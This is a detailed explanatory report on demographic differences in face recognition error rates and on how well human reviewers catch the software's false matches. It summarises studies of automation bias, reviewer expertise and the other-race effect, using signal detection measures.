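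More detailed pictures might also reduce false matches. Grother and colleagues describe a method from 2004 that tells identical twins apart by their skin texture. The method needs high-resolution images, but many systems use images of 640 by 480 pixels or smaller.

### Adding an iris scan or fingerprint

Iris scans address false matches more directly, because the patterns that iris software uses differ even between identical twins. Grother and colleagues cite a 2019 study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which false matches were no more common between people of the same sex, age and race than between people who differed. They suggest requiring both the face and the iris to match.

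Suppose the gate uses the threshold of 65.4 from the table and adds an iris scanner with an FMR of 1 in 100,000 and an FNMR of 1%. If the errors are independent, group Y's combined FMR falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 million. Group X's is still five times lower, but both are so low that the difference hardly matters. However, false rejections rise from 0.7% to about 1.7%, because an honest traveller now has to pass both checks. The owner could reverse some of that increase by lowering the face threshold.

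The iris check doesn't seem to introduce a large gap in misses. In March 2026 results for one iris algorithm, NIST found that sex, race and eye colour explained almost none of the variation in misses across 311,452 searches. NIST had enough data to report results only for Black and white people.

The practical obstacles are larger. Cameras need near-infrared light to capture the irises of brown eyes, and scanning irises from a distance is difficult and expensive. Grother notes that passports rarely store iris images, so a border agency would first have to collect them. Some passports do store fingerprints, but Grother and colleagues left fingerprints out of their proposal because a system can't capture them at the same moment as a face. People with worn fingers, like some of the Indian pensioners, would also have trouble using fingerprints.

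### What testers have to report

In October 2024, ISO/IEC published a standard for measuring these gaps, ISO/IEC 19795-10. It requires testers to write a plan before testing that names the groups, the error rates, the size of difference they want to detect and the number of people they need. Testers must establish sex by self-report or DNA. They should not guess a person's group from the photograph under test, because something like a distorted lens could affect both the guess and the similarity score.

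The standard requires testers to report the people tested, the intended use, the policy for managing thresholds, the handling of exceptions and the uncertainty in their results. It covers differences between groups in matching errors, failures to enrol and how long the process takes. Linghu and colleagues say it recommends one threshold for all groups.

The standard gives no method for finding the cause of a gap and sets no maximum acceptable size. Regulators and buyers can set their own limits. A revision began in January 2025, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10*.

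### Should there be a limit?

Grother and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had formally specified a tolerable gap between groups for any biometric application. One argument for setting a limit is that sellers and agencies otherwise choose their own test of fairness. The Home Office, for example, told Wilding and Boffey that its new police algorithm had "no statistically significant bias". Whether a gap is statistically significant depends partly on how many searches are tested. False positive rates of 0.2% and 0.4% would not differ significantly after 1,000 searches for each group, but they would after 100,000. A limit would also give developers a stronger reason to reduce the gap.

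The main argument against a general limit is that the same gap does different harm in different uses. A developer could also meet a limit on the ratio between groups by making the best group's results worse. Proving compliance also takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that one group's false match rate is below 1 in 5,000, a tester needs about 15,000 independent comparisons without a single false match, or about 750,000 for 50 groups.

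These are good reasons not to set one ratio for every system, but the first two don't apply to a cap on each group's error rate for a particular use. Nobody can meet such a cap by making another group's results worse. If the European Union applied the 0.05% FMR limit for its Entry/Exit System to comparisons within every group, the algorithm that falsely matched 1 in 72 pairs of older Nigerian women would have an error rate 28 times the limit for that group.

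## How well can people spot a false match unaided?

A limit on false matches would still leave some, and many systems rely on a person to catch them. People can do this, but they make many mistakes. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of photographs to 801 untrained people without telling them what the software had decided. The participants caught between 79% and 91.5% of the false matches, depending on how strict a threshold the pair had passed, but they also rejected a third of the correct matches.

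### Why strangers' faces are hard to compare

Most people can recognise a friend in a bad photograph because they have seen the friend in many lights and moods and know what stays the same. Comparing strangers' faces is harder, because a reviewer may have only two pictures and has to work out which differences belong to the face. Two photographs of one person can differ in lighting, expression, camera and age, and photographs of two different people can be alike in all of these.

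The average person gets 10–30% of these judgments wrong, depending on the test, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. Individual accuracy ranges from nearly perfect to barely better than guessing.

People often make errors when matching faces, even with good photographs. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1999 experiment in which people looked for a young man in a line-up of ten sharp, front-facing portraits. They made errors 30% of the time, even though the pictures were taken only minutes apart. Errors are more common when the pictures are over a year apart, and a passport photograph can be ten years old.

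### Sensitivity and criterion

The share of false matches a reviewer catches is a poor measure of skill on its own, because a reviewer who always answers "different people" will catch all of them but also reject every honest traveller. Psychologists distinguish a person's *sensitivity*, or how well they can tell whether two faces belong to the same person, from their *criterion*, or how readily they answer "same".

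Both measures use two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of same-person pairs that the reviewer calls "same". The false acceptance rate, F, is the share of different-person pairs that the reviewer calls "same". Sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the person is guessing, and higher values mean they are better at telling "same" pairs from "different" ones. A positive c means the person leans towards answering "different", and a negative c means a lean towards "same".

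Suppose a reviewer accepts 67% of same-person pairs and 8.5% of different-person pairs. Then z(H) is 0.44 and z(F) is −1.37, so d′ is 0.44 + 1.37, or 1.81. The criterion is −½ × (0.44 − 1.37), or just under 0.5, so this reviewer leans towards "different".

A second reviewer who is just as good at telling faces apart (the same d′) but has a c of 0 would accept about 82% of same-person pairs and 18% of different-person pairs, letting through twice as many false matches as the first. Being told by a supervisor to stop holding up the queue might cause this kind of change in c.

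### Passport officers did no better than students

White and colleagues tested people on a task from the Australian Passport Office, which looks for applicants who already have a passport under another name. Cognitec software searched more than a million passport photographs for each applicant and listed the eight most similar faces. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that none of the faces matched. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant.

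In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists. They were right on only 45.1% of lists for adults in their forties, 41.1% for teenagers and young adults, and 39.0% for children aged 6 to 13. The children's photographs were taken about six years apart and the adults' nearly ten, but children's faces change faster.

The second experiment compared untrained people with two groups of passport staff, officers and examiners. The officers checked about 60 lists like these a day as part of their job and had little training in comparing faces. The examiners were specialists who investigated suspected fraud, and some gave evidence in court.

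| Group | People | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, because half of the lists contained no match. That person would never have caught a fraudster, so the score understates how useful the officers were, although they also often picked the wrong face.

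Practice alone didn't seem to help. The officers had worked at the passport office for between two months and 26 years, and those with longer service were no more accurate. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

The examiners did better mainly because they picked fewer wrong faces. When the right person was on the list, they were as likely as anyone else to answer that the person was missing. They were therefore better at spotting differences, which is the skill needed to catch a false match. With only seven examiners, though, the 20-point advantage is a rough estimate, and the experiment couldn't separate the effects of training and feedback from natural talent. Everyone had 18 seconds per list, much less than an examiner would normally take.

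Natural talent can evidently help a lot. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) gave the same kind of test to seven *super-recognisers*, people with exceptional ability to recognise faces. They scored 76%, not significantly different from the examiners' 69%.

### The spread within each profession

Examiners do better still when they have time and their usual tools. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave professionals and super-recognisers three months to judge 20 difficult pairs, while students judged the same pairs in a single session.

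The researchers measured each person's accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that the person gives a randomly chosen same-person pair a higher "same" rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfectly separating the two kinds of pair gives 1.

| Group | People | Median AUC | Share scoring above the 95th percentile of students |
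|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 36% |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | 5%, by definition |

The reviewers in this study had training in faster, less rigorous comparisons, such as those that produce leads for the police. They were better prepared than the Australian passport officers, so the two studies don't conflict.

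Every specialist group included at least one person who scored below the median student, and every group except the students included someone with a perfect score. A job title is therefore weak evidence that a particular person is good at the task. In a UNSW Sydney news release, White, who worked on both studies, called this variability a problem because often just one examiner presents a face comparison in court.

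Some of the spread may be luck, since only eight of the pairs showed different people. Examiners gave these pairs the strongest "same person" rating in only 0.9% of judgments, or about 4 of 456.

### How far algorithms have moved since

The best algorithm in the 2018 study was from 2017 and scored 0.96, slightly above the median examiner. One from 2015 scored 0.68, the same as the students.

Newer software is much more accurate than both. For *Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification* (Jeckeln, Marquis and colleagues, 2023), NIST ran two commercial systems, from Idemia and Rank One Computing, on the 2018 pairs. Both systems perfectly separated the matching pairs from the non-matching ones, while untrained people had a median score of 0.604. The systems also made no errors on 20 new pairs that the researchers chose for their difficulty.

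Grother now describes software as far superior to people at comparing strangers, especially when the person comparing them is tired, hurried, untrained or looking at an unfamiliar group. People may still do better with faces they know well, and with twins and siblings if the pictures are good. They may also be better at ruling out a match when a small feature, such as a scar, appears in only one picture.

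A reviewer therefore has to catch the mistakes of a system that is usually more accurate than they are. The older studies provide little evidence of how well people can do this, because they did not test people on pairs that current software had wrongly matched at a realistic threshold.

### Testing people on the software's own mistakes

Edakoth and colleagues ran a test of this kind with four commercial algorithms, each of which missed no more than 1% of genuine matches at every threshold tested. The algorithms made about 9 million comparisons in total, using passport-quality photographs of 2,087 people.

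For each algorithm, the researchers found the thresholds that gave false match rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. These thresholds divide the false matches into three bands. Pairs in the loosest band match at the 1-in-1,000 threshold but not at the 1-in-10,000 threshold, while pairs in the strictest band match at the 1-in-100,000 threshold but not at the 1-in-a-million threshold.

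After removing twins, the researchers took the three highest-scoring false matches from each band. They added the three genuine matches with the lowest scores above the 1-in-a-million threshold, which gave 12 pairs for each algorithm.

About 200 people with no training in comparing faces reviewed each algorithm's pairs on an iPad, in random order and with no time limit. For each pair, they chose one of seven answers, from "absolutely certain these are different people" to "absolutely certain this is the same person". The results below count "not sure" as "different". The researchers hid the software's decisions because seeing them could influence the answers.

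| False match rate of the band | False matches accepted | False matches caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 10% | About 90% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 79% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The percentages in the middle row are calculated from its d′ and c. Most of the decline came in the strictest band.

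Edakoth and colleagues found that untrained people still caught 79% of the hardest false matches, at the strictest setting, down from 91.5%. Wrong acceptances more than doubled, from 8.5% to 21%. The researchers write at one point that detection rates "dropped by more than half", but that doesn't match their figures.

The researchers also interpret the fall in c as people becoming less cautious. But the pairs came in random order. All three bands also use the same hit rate of 67%, so any rise in wrong acceptances automatically lowers c, by half as much as it lowers d′. The simplest explanation is that the faces were harder to tell apart.

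That hit rate also shows that reviewers this vigilant could reject many correct matches. Suppose the software sends a reviewer 1,000 matches, of which 10 are false. At the rates for the strictest band, the reviewer would catch about 8 of the 10, but would also reject about 327 of the 990 correct matches. Real reviewers would probably reject fewer, because the test used only the weakest genuine matches. An agency that reports how many false matches its staff catch should still report how many correct ones they reject.

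### Why stricter thresholds leave harder cases

A false match at a loose threshold may involve two people who look only moderately alike. Raising the threshold removes those pairs first and leaves the ones the software scores as most similar. Software and people compare faces differently, but their results agree enough that the remaining pairs also look more alike to a human.

Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) had predicted this in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. They expected false matches at secure settings to be rare but much harder for people to detect than the software's misses, which may have a cause that a person can easily see, such as a face mask or an injury.

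This doesn't mean an owner should lower the threshold to make reviewing easier. The table applies the study's rates to an invented set of 10 million comparisons between different people.

| False match rate of the band | False matches in the band | Left after review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 765 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 900 | About 90 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 90 | 19 |

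If a system's threshold were 1 in 1,000, reviewers would see the false matches from all three bands and accept nearly 900. If it were 1 in 100,000, they would accept 19 from the strictest band, plus some of the 10 that score even higher, which the study didn't test. An owner who assumed that reviewers would catch 91.5% of the stricter system's false matches would expect about 9 to get through, but at least twice as many would.

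White and colleagues suggest that facial recognition software made the reviewers' task harder by finding close lookalikes in a database of more than a million people. A larger database gives the software more chances to find someone who could also fool the reviewer.

### Equally accurate algorithms, different human results

People were better at catching false matches from some algorithms than from others. The table shows results for the strictest band, with percentages calculated from the published d′ and c.

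| Algorithm | d′ | False matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.31 | About 16% |
| B | 1.19 | About 24% |
| C | 1.06 | About 29% |
| D | 1.44 | About 17% |

Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may rely more than others on the features people use. If the software and the reviewer both rely on the shape of the eyes and jaw, someone with similar eyes and a similar jaw may fool both. A reviewer who notices something the software doesn't use has a better chance of catching the mistake. The researchers therefore recommend that buyers consider both how many errors an algorithm makes and how well people can catch them.

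This recommendation is sensible, but the ranking of the four algorithms is less reliable than it seems from the number of reviewers, because each algorithm supplied only three false matches per band. One unusually close pair of lookalikes could change an algorithm's result a great deal. Some pairs also appeared in more than one algorithm's set, leaving only nine different pairs in the strictest band. A buyer would need a test with many more pairs before using this ranking to choose algorithm D over algorithm C.

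Reviewers may have done better or worse in the study than they would at work. The photographs were clear and evenly lit, unlike many from street cameras. The pool of about 2,000 people was also far smaller than a police database, so the closest lookalikes were probably less alike than those a police search would find. On the other hand, the researchers chose the most similar pairs in each band, and trained examiners would probably do better.

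The mix of pairs was also unusual, since nine of the 12 showed different people. This may have encouraged participants to answer "different". At a real checkpoint, most of the software's matches are correct. White and colleagues cite laboratory studies of identity checks in which people were worse at detecting mismatches when only 10% of pairs were mismatched. Reviewers who see one false match a month may well catch fewer than 79% of them.

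### Faces from other groups

People are usually worse at recognising and comparing faces from racial groups other than their own. Psychologists call this the *other-race effect*. It could matter a great deal at a border, where officers see travellers from all over the world.

Lack of experience with people of another race seems to be an important cause of difficulty recognizing their faces. *Specifying the role of expertise in person perception*, a research summary, reports that about 8% of people were "face-blind" for other-race faces. Low contact with the other group was a risk factor, but these people did not seem to be trying less hard.

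Natural skill at perceiving faces doesn't fully make up for a lack of contact with people of other races. In *Perceptual Tuning Through Contact* (2020), a study of 583 White participants, those who were better at perceiving faces had a smaller other-race effect only if they also had such contact. An agency that hires super-recognisers should therefore test them on faces like those they will see at work.

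Specialist training may not make up for the difficulty of matching faces of another race. *Perceptual Expertise of Forensic Examiners and Reviewers* (Yates, Cavazos, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2024) found that examiners did better than untrained people on faces of their own race, but about the same on faces of another race. Examiners kept an advantage when someone had disguised themselves to look like another person. So an examiner's skill at catching deliberate impostors may be much less useful when the impostor and the passport holder are both from a less familiar group.

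The size of the effect varies with the task. In *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (Dooley, Downing and colleagues, 2021), 545 Americans compared pairs of celebrity photographs and searched for a celebrity among nine faces. When the celebrity's skin type matched their own, they did about 1% better on the pairs and 4.5% better on the search. The effect may therefore be larger when people choose from a candidate list than when they compare a single pair.

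Jeckeln and colleagues chose pairs of faces that were equally difficult for Black and White participants, so their test could not have shown an other-race effect. Their finding that both groups did about equally well on Black and White faces is therefore not evidence against the effect.

White and colleagues found the reverse of the usual pattern, with 52.3% accuracy for non-Caucasian applicants and 48.1% for Caucasian ones. They suggest this happened because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had more Caucasian faces to search and could find closer lookalikes. Which faces are hardest for a reviewer can therefore depend on who is in the database as well as on the reviewer's own experience.

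### Do people and software confuse the same groups?

Human review would most reduce the gaps in error rates between groups if people were good at telling apart the faces that software confuses. The evidence suggests that people share at least some of the software's weaknesses.

Dooley and colleagues gave the same questions to people and to six face recognition models they trained. Both faces in each pair had the same sex and skin type, so neither trait could reveal the answer. The table shows the share of pairs judged correctly.

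| Person pictured | People | Researchers' models |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 73.4% | 92.0% |
| Darker-skinned men | 80.1% | 94.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 78.7% | 94.9% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 83.1% | 94.9% |

People made far more errors than the models, but both did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates about 1.6 times those on lighter-skinned men.

These results count false matches and misses together, so they don't show whether people fail to spot false matches for the same groups. Some participants may also have recognised the celebrities, and celebrities from some groups may have been more widely known than those from others. Two of the three commercial systems in the study made too few errors for a useful comparison between groups.

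Older evidence suggests that people and software can both be less accurate on faces from a less familiar racial group, but to different degrees. Jeckeln and colleagues describe a comparison using algorithms from 2006. Combined Western algorithms did better on Caucasian faces, and combined East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian faces. People also had a small advantage with faces of their own race, but the software's accuracy fell much more sharply on the less familiar group. A person could have corrected some of the software's bias at that time, but the people in the comparison were also more accurate than the software in every condition, which is no longer true.

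Evidence is missing on how often reviewers accept current software's false matches in each demographic group. Edakoth and colleagues broke their results down by threshold and algorithm, but not by the race, sex or age of the people pictured. Their study therefore can't show whether a reviewer would catch a false match between two older Nigerian women as often as one between two young Polish men.

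Suppose software makes 10 false matches in group A and 100 in group B. If reviewers catch 80% in both groups, 2 and 20 remain, so group B still has ten times as many. If they catch 90% in group A but only 70% in group B, 1 and 30 remain, so group B has 30 times as many. To leave 2 in each group, reviewers would have to catch 80% of group A's false matches and 98% of group B's.

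## What does seeing the machine's answer do to human judgment?

People who see the machine's answer shift their own judgment towards it, but they don't simply copy it. If the machine is accurate, seeing its answer makes them more accurate on average. They still usually do worse than the machine alone, because they accept some of its wrong answers (*over-reliance*) and reject many of its correct ones (*under-reliance*). The same person often does both in one sitting.

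### Three things called deference

People use "deference" and "automation bias" for at least three things, which call for different remedies.

A reviewer with a *shifted criterion* can tell faces apart as well as before, but needs less resemblance to answer "same" after the machine reports a match. Sensitivity (d′) stays the same and the criterion (c) falls.

With *reduced effort*, the reviewer looks less carefully because the machine has already answered. If this happens, the reviewer's sensitivity should fall, or the reviewer should spend less time on the faces.

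With *reasonable reliance*, the reviewer treats the machine's answer as evidence and weighs it according to its accuracy. This also shifts the criterion, so a shift alone doesn't show that the reviewer has done anything wrong.

Signal detection theory, which d′ and c come from, gives the criterion that minimises the expected cost of a reviewer's mistakes:

c = ln(odds × cost ratio) ÷ d′

The odds here are the odds that the machine's match is wrong, and the cost ratio is how many times worse it is to accept a false match than to reject a correct one.

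Suppose 1 in 42 of the machine's matches is false and the reviewer's d′ is 1.67, which is typical of volunteers in the experiments below. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best c is about −2.2. The reviewer would then accept 92% of the false matches and reject only about 1 in 900 of the correct ones. No one with the same d′ could make fewer mistakes overall, but this reviewer is nearly useless as a check on the machine.

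If accepting a false match were 41 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the best c would be 0, and the reviewer would catch 80% of the false matches but reject 20% of the correct ones. So an agency that wants reviewers to catch false matches can't also expect them to agree with the machine nearly all the time, unless they are much better than average at comparing faces. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the machine's false matches are no harder to spot than other pairs of different people.

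### How a label changes people's answers

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces. Half of the pairs showed the same person. The researchers later excluded 33 people who got two easy celebrity pairs wrong.

One group of volunteers saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, either "same person" on green or "different people" on orange, and read that a computer or another person had made the decision. Each pair was labeled "same person" in half of the booklets and "different people" in the other half, so half of the labels were wrong. They all rated each pair on a seven-point scale, and "not sure" counts as "different" in the table.

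| Label | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

Volunteers accepted 25% of different-person pairs when the pairs were wrongly labelled as the same person, and 17% when the label was right. The effect was modest, since people still rejected three-quarters of the wrongly labelled pairs. The labels moved the average rating by 0.39 of a step on the scale. The full-step shift reported in the paper's abstract describes the middle of the scale, around "not sure".

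The experiment shows that people shifted their criterion for calling two faces a match. It found no sign that they put in less effort, which is how Fysh and Bindemann had explained a similar result in 2018, suggesting that labels drew attention away from the faces. The labels in their study came from imaginary software that was right on 60% of pairs, wrong on 20% and undecided on 20%. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people in that study were more accurate when the label was correct and less accurate when it was wrong, even when told to ignore the labels.

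Howard and colleagues found overlapping confidence intervals for the three d′ values in Maryland, where d′ should have fallen if labels distracted people. The overlap doesn't rule out a small fall. A dozen pairs with no time limit are also a poor test of whether people put in less effort over a long shift.

The experiment also cannot show whether the volunteers were wrong to rely on the labels. Labels that are right half the time deserve no weight, but nobody had told the volunteers how accurate the labels were, and it was sensible to assume that a computer is usually right. The volunteers do not seem to have weighed the source carefully, though. More of them said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18%) than a computer's (8%), yet labels from either source had nearly the same effect.

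### People with a machine do worse than the machine alone

Modern passport gates are far more accurate than an aid that is wrong half the time. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five online experiments, mostly with much more accurate aids. Volunteers judged 84 pairs of faces alone, then another 84 with an on-screen line reading "Computer says: same" or "Computer says: different". They knew that the final decision was theirs and that they should correct the computer when they thought it was wrong.

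The answers came from a real face recognition network. It had made no mistakes on these faces, so in most of the experiments the researchers reversed its answers on the pairs closest to its threshold.

| Machine's accuracy | Condition | People | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Answer only | 53 | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Answer and similarity score | 48 | 76.2% | 86.6% |
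| 92.9% | Answer only | 45 | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | Volunteers not told the accuracy | 52 | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 90.5% | Wrong on pairs people find easy | 38 | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 90.5% | Wrong on pairs people find hard | 47 | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| 54.8% | Answer only | 46 | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | Volunteers not told the accuracy | 49 | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Volunteers who did both halves alone changed by about one percentage point at most, so practice doesn't explain the gains. Every accurate machine helped the group that used it, but each of those groups would have done better still by copying the machine's answers.

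Under-reliance accounts for most of the shortfall. In the first row, volunteers made about 14 mistakes in 84 pairs, while the machine made two. Even if they accepted both of the machine's mistakes, they must have overruled about 12 of its 82 correct answers, although the researchers had told them twice exactly how accurate it was.

The same experiment also showed over-reliance on the machine. Compared with people's accuracy on the same pairs without the machine's answer, a wrong "same" lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points and a wrong "different" lowered it by about 5. Each figure comes from only two pairs of faces, so both are rough estimates.

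The researchers expected people to do better when the machine's mistakes were obvious, so they built one machine that was wrong only on pairs that about 90% or more of people judge correctly alone. Volunteers who followed this machine on hard pairs and corrected it on easy ones should have beaten its 90.5% accuracy. Instead, the volunteers scored 82.9%, about the same as the group whose machine was wrong on the hardest pairs, and their accuracy on the easy pairs fell when the machine gave the wrong answer. This is troubling because catching obvious mistakes is one of the main reasons to involve a human.

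People who worked with the useless machine were about as accurate as before, even when they had been told only that it would be right on "most" pairs. They evidently noticed that something was wrong with it, so they weren't following it blindly.

These experiments show that people did not give the machine the weight it deserved. They are less able to show whether it shifted people's criterion. Carragher and Hancock found that the machine had no effect on the average criterion, but the accurate machines answered "same" and "different" equally often, so shifts in opposite directions would have cancelled out.

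Teamwork would have achieved little even if the volunteers had been more rational. By the formula for the best criterion, someone of average ability who weighed the 97.6% machine's answers perfectly would have beaten it by only about a tenth of a percentage point. To add much more, a reviewer needs to be good at the pairs the machine gets wrong. The experiments suggest that this is uncommon, because people and the network tended to do worse on the same pairs. People's accuracy correlated with the network's scores at 0.56 for same-person pairs and, more weakly, at −0.27 for different-person pairs.

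Similarly, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that the algorithm outperformed most people even when they had its help.

### Does it help to trust the machine?

Trusting the machine improves people's judgments when it is right and worsens them when it is wrong. In another online experiment, 160 Americans judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with help from a machine they knew was 95% accurate. Their average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%, still below the machine's. Accuracy rose more among the 130 people who said beforehand that they trusted the machine to help than among the 30 who did not.

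The machine was wrong on two pairs in each person's set. Of these two, people who trusted the machine got 1.06 right on average, and people who didn't got 1.33. Both groups had got nearly 1.6 right on the same kind of pairs without the machine's answer. So even people who didn't trust the machine did worse when they saw a wrong answer, and those who trusted it did little better than chance. The comparison wasn't planned in advance and one group was small, so the difference between the groups needs to be confirmed by another study.

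Staff whose job is to catch the machine's mistakes could be wrong to trust it more, even though an employer who measured only average accuracy would conclude that they should.

Fifteen of the 160 people got every pair right, accepting the machine's 38 correct answers and overruling its two wrong ones. They were better than average at matching faces without the machine's help, though some were probably also lucky, since there were only two mistakes to catch. Another eight matched the machine's 95% accuracy by accepting all its answers. Eight more also scored 95%, but they did so by catching both mistakes and overruling two correct answers, so an employer couldn't tell from the score alone which of these reviewers were actually checking.

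Volunteers seemed to know that, even with the machine's help, they would be less accurate than the machine alone. They knew it was 95% accurate, but on average they predicted that they would score 81.5% when using it.

### Hard faces give the machine more influence

The machine's influence also depends on how hard the faces are to match. In *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) recruited 320 people in five European countries and divided them into 16 groups of 20. Each person judged 30 pairs, of which 24 showed the same person. They answered first, then saw the machine's suggestion with its similarity score, and could change their answer. Anyone who got more than 24 pairs right earned a 30% bonus.

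| Machine's accuracy | Easier pairs, before and after | Harder pairs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% to 80% | 58% to 65% |
| 50% | 69% to 66% | 55% to 56% |
| 5% | 64% to 61% | 54% to 38% |

A machine that was nearly always wrong lowered people's accuracy by only three percentage points on the easier pairs, but by 16 on the harder pairs, more than twice as much as the accurate machine raised it. People who judged the easier pairs rated the accurate machine as more useful than the inaccurate ones, while those who judged the harder pairs rated all three about the same.

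This makes sense if reviewers assess a machine by comparing its answers with their own. They can spot a wrong suggestion when the faces are easy, but when the faces are hard they have no good way to tell whether a disagreement is the machine's mistake, and nobody gives them the correct answer afterwards. Relying on the machine when unsure is reasonable if the machine is good, but reviewers can't tell whether it is good in the cases where they need it most.

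People committed to an answer before seeing the suggestion, so when they changed it, the cause was the suggestion itself and not reduced effort on the first look. Four-fifths of the pairs showed the same person, so the study provides more evidence about wrongful rejections than about false matches. A machine that is wrong 95% of the time is also unrealistic, because an agency would soon stop using it.

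A machine that gets worse is more realistic, because cameras, lighting and software change. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues tested one whose accuracy fell from 95% to 50% and then to 5%. On the easier pairs, its suggestions lowered people's accuracy from 71% to 67% when they weren't told about the changes, and from 70% to 69% when they were notified of each one. The researchers conclude that a good start can make people rely on a machine for too long. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the two declines differ by only three percentage points and each group had only 20 people.

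Other conditions that make comparison harder seem to have a similar effect. Barragan and colleagues found that labels had more influence when the faces wore masks. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports the same effect when people had to hurry. A reviewer with a blurred picture and a long queue is therefore likely to depend more on the machine than a volunteer with clear photographs and plenty of time.

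### Scores and rankings in a search

In a police search, the reviewer usually sees several candidates, often with a score beside each. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested whether the scores affect how alike the faces look. They showed 149 American volunteers a surveillance picture of a robbery suspect beside three candidates, all lookalikes found online. They randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84.

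| Score shown | Average similarity rating, from 1 to 7 | Share of wrong picks |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

People who saw the same face with a higher score thought it looked more like the suspect, but the score did not affect whom they picked. The researchers had predicted that it would, so the experiment supports only half of their idea about automation.

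All three scores may have been too high to help volunteers tell the candidates apart, because 84 out of 100 sounds like a good match. That could also explain why 74% of volunteers picked a candidate even though none was correct. To test this, the researchers would have needed a group that saw no scores.

Facts about a person's past affected the choice more clearly than scores did. In a second task, each candidate had a random biographical detail instead of a score. Among volunteers who picked someone, 51% chose the man with convictions for similar crimes, 26% the man who had been in prison when the robbery happened, and 23% the man who had served in the Coast Guard. Some police systems display a candidate's record beside the face, so a reviewer may take in both kinds of information at once. The two tasks used suspects of different races, which could partly explain why the biographical details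 had a clearer effect than the scores.

The best evidence on trained specialists comes from fingerprint examination. Examiners search a database for matches to an unknown print, and the software lists similar prints, with the most similar at the top. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 experiment in which Dror and his colleagues shuffled such lists before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

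That experiment is the only one here to measure how people divided their effort. The examiners kept working, but they spent more of their time on the print the software appeared to favour. Volunteers who rate one pair at a time can't show this effect, because they have no alternatives to divide their time between.

It makes sense for an examiner to start at the top of the list, since the true match is more likely to be there. The harm comes when the ranking also affects the examiner's final decision. A court may treat the ranking and the examiner's opinion as two pieces of evidence that agree, but if the ranking partly persuaded the examiner, the court has counted some of the same evidence twice. Reliance that is reasonable for an examiner who wants the right answer can mislead people who think the examiner reached that answer independently.

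### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Most of these experiments make errors, impostors or both far more common than they are at a border. Impostors are harder to catch when they are rare, even without a machine's answer. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study by Papesh and Goldinger in which some pairs of faces were mismatched, meaning they showed different people. Participants missed a quarter of the mismatched pairs when these made up half of all pairs, and nearly half when they made up only 10%.

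The formula for the best criterion helps explain this. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the machine's matches is false, and approving a false match is as bad as rejecting a true one. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.67 who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would catch only about 1 in 2,000 of the false matches. That reviewer would approve almost everything and be right 99.9% of the time.

If the agency required a neutral criterion of 0, the reviewer would catch four of the five false matches in 5,000. The reviewer would also reject about 1,000 correct matches, so roughly 250 honest people would face further questions for each false match caught.

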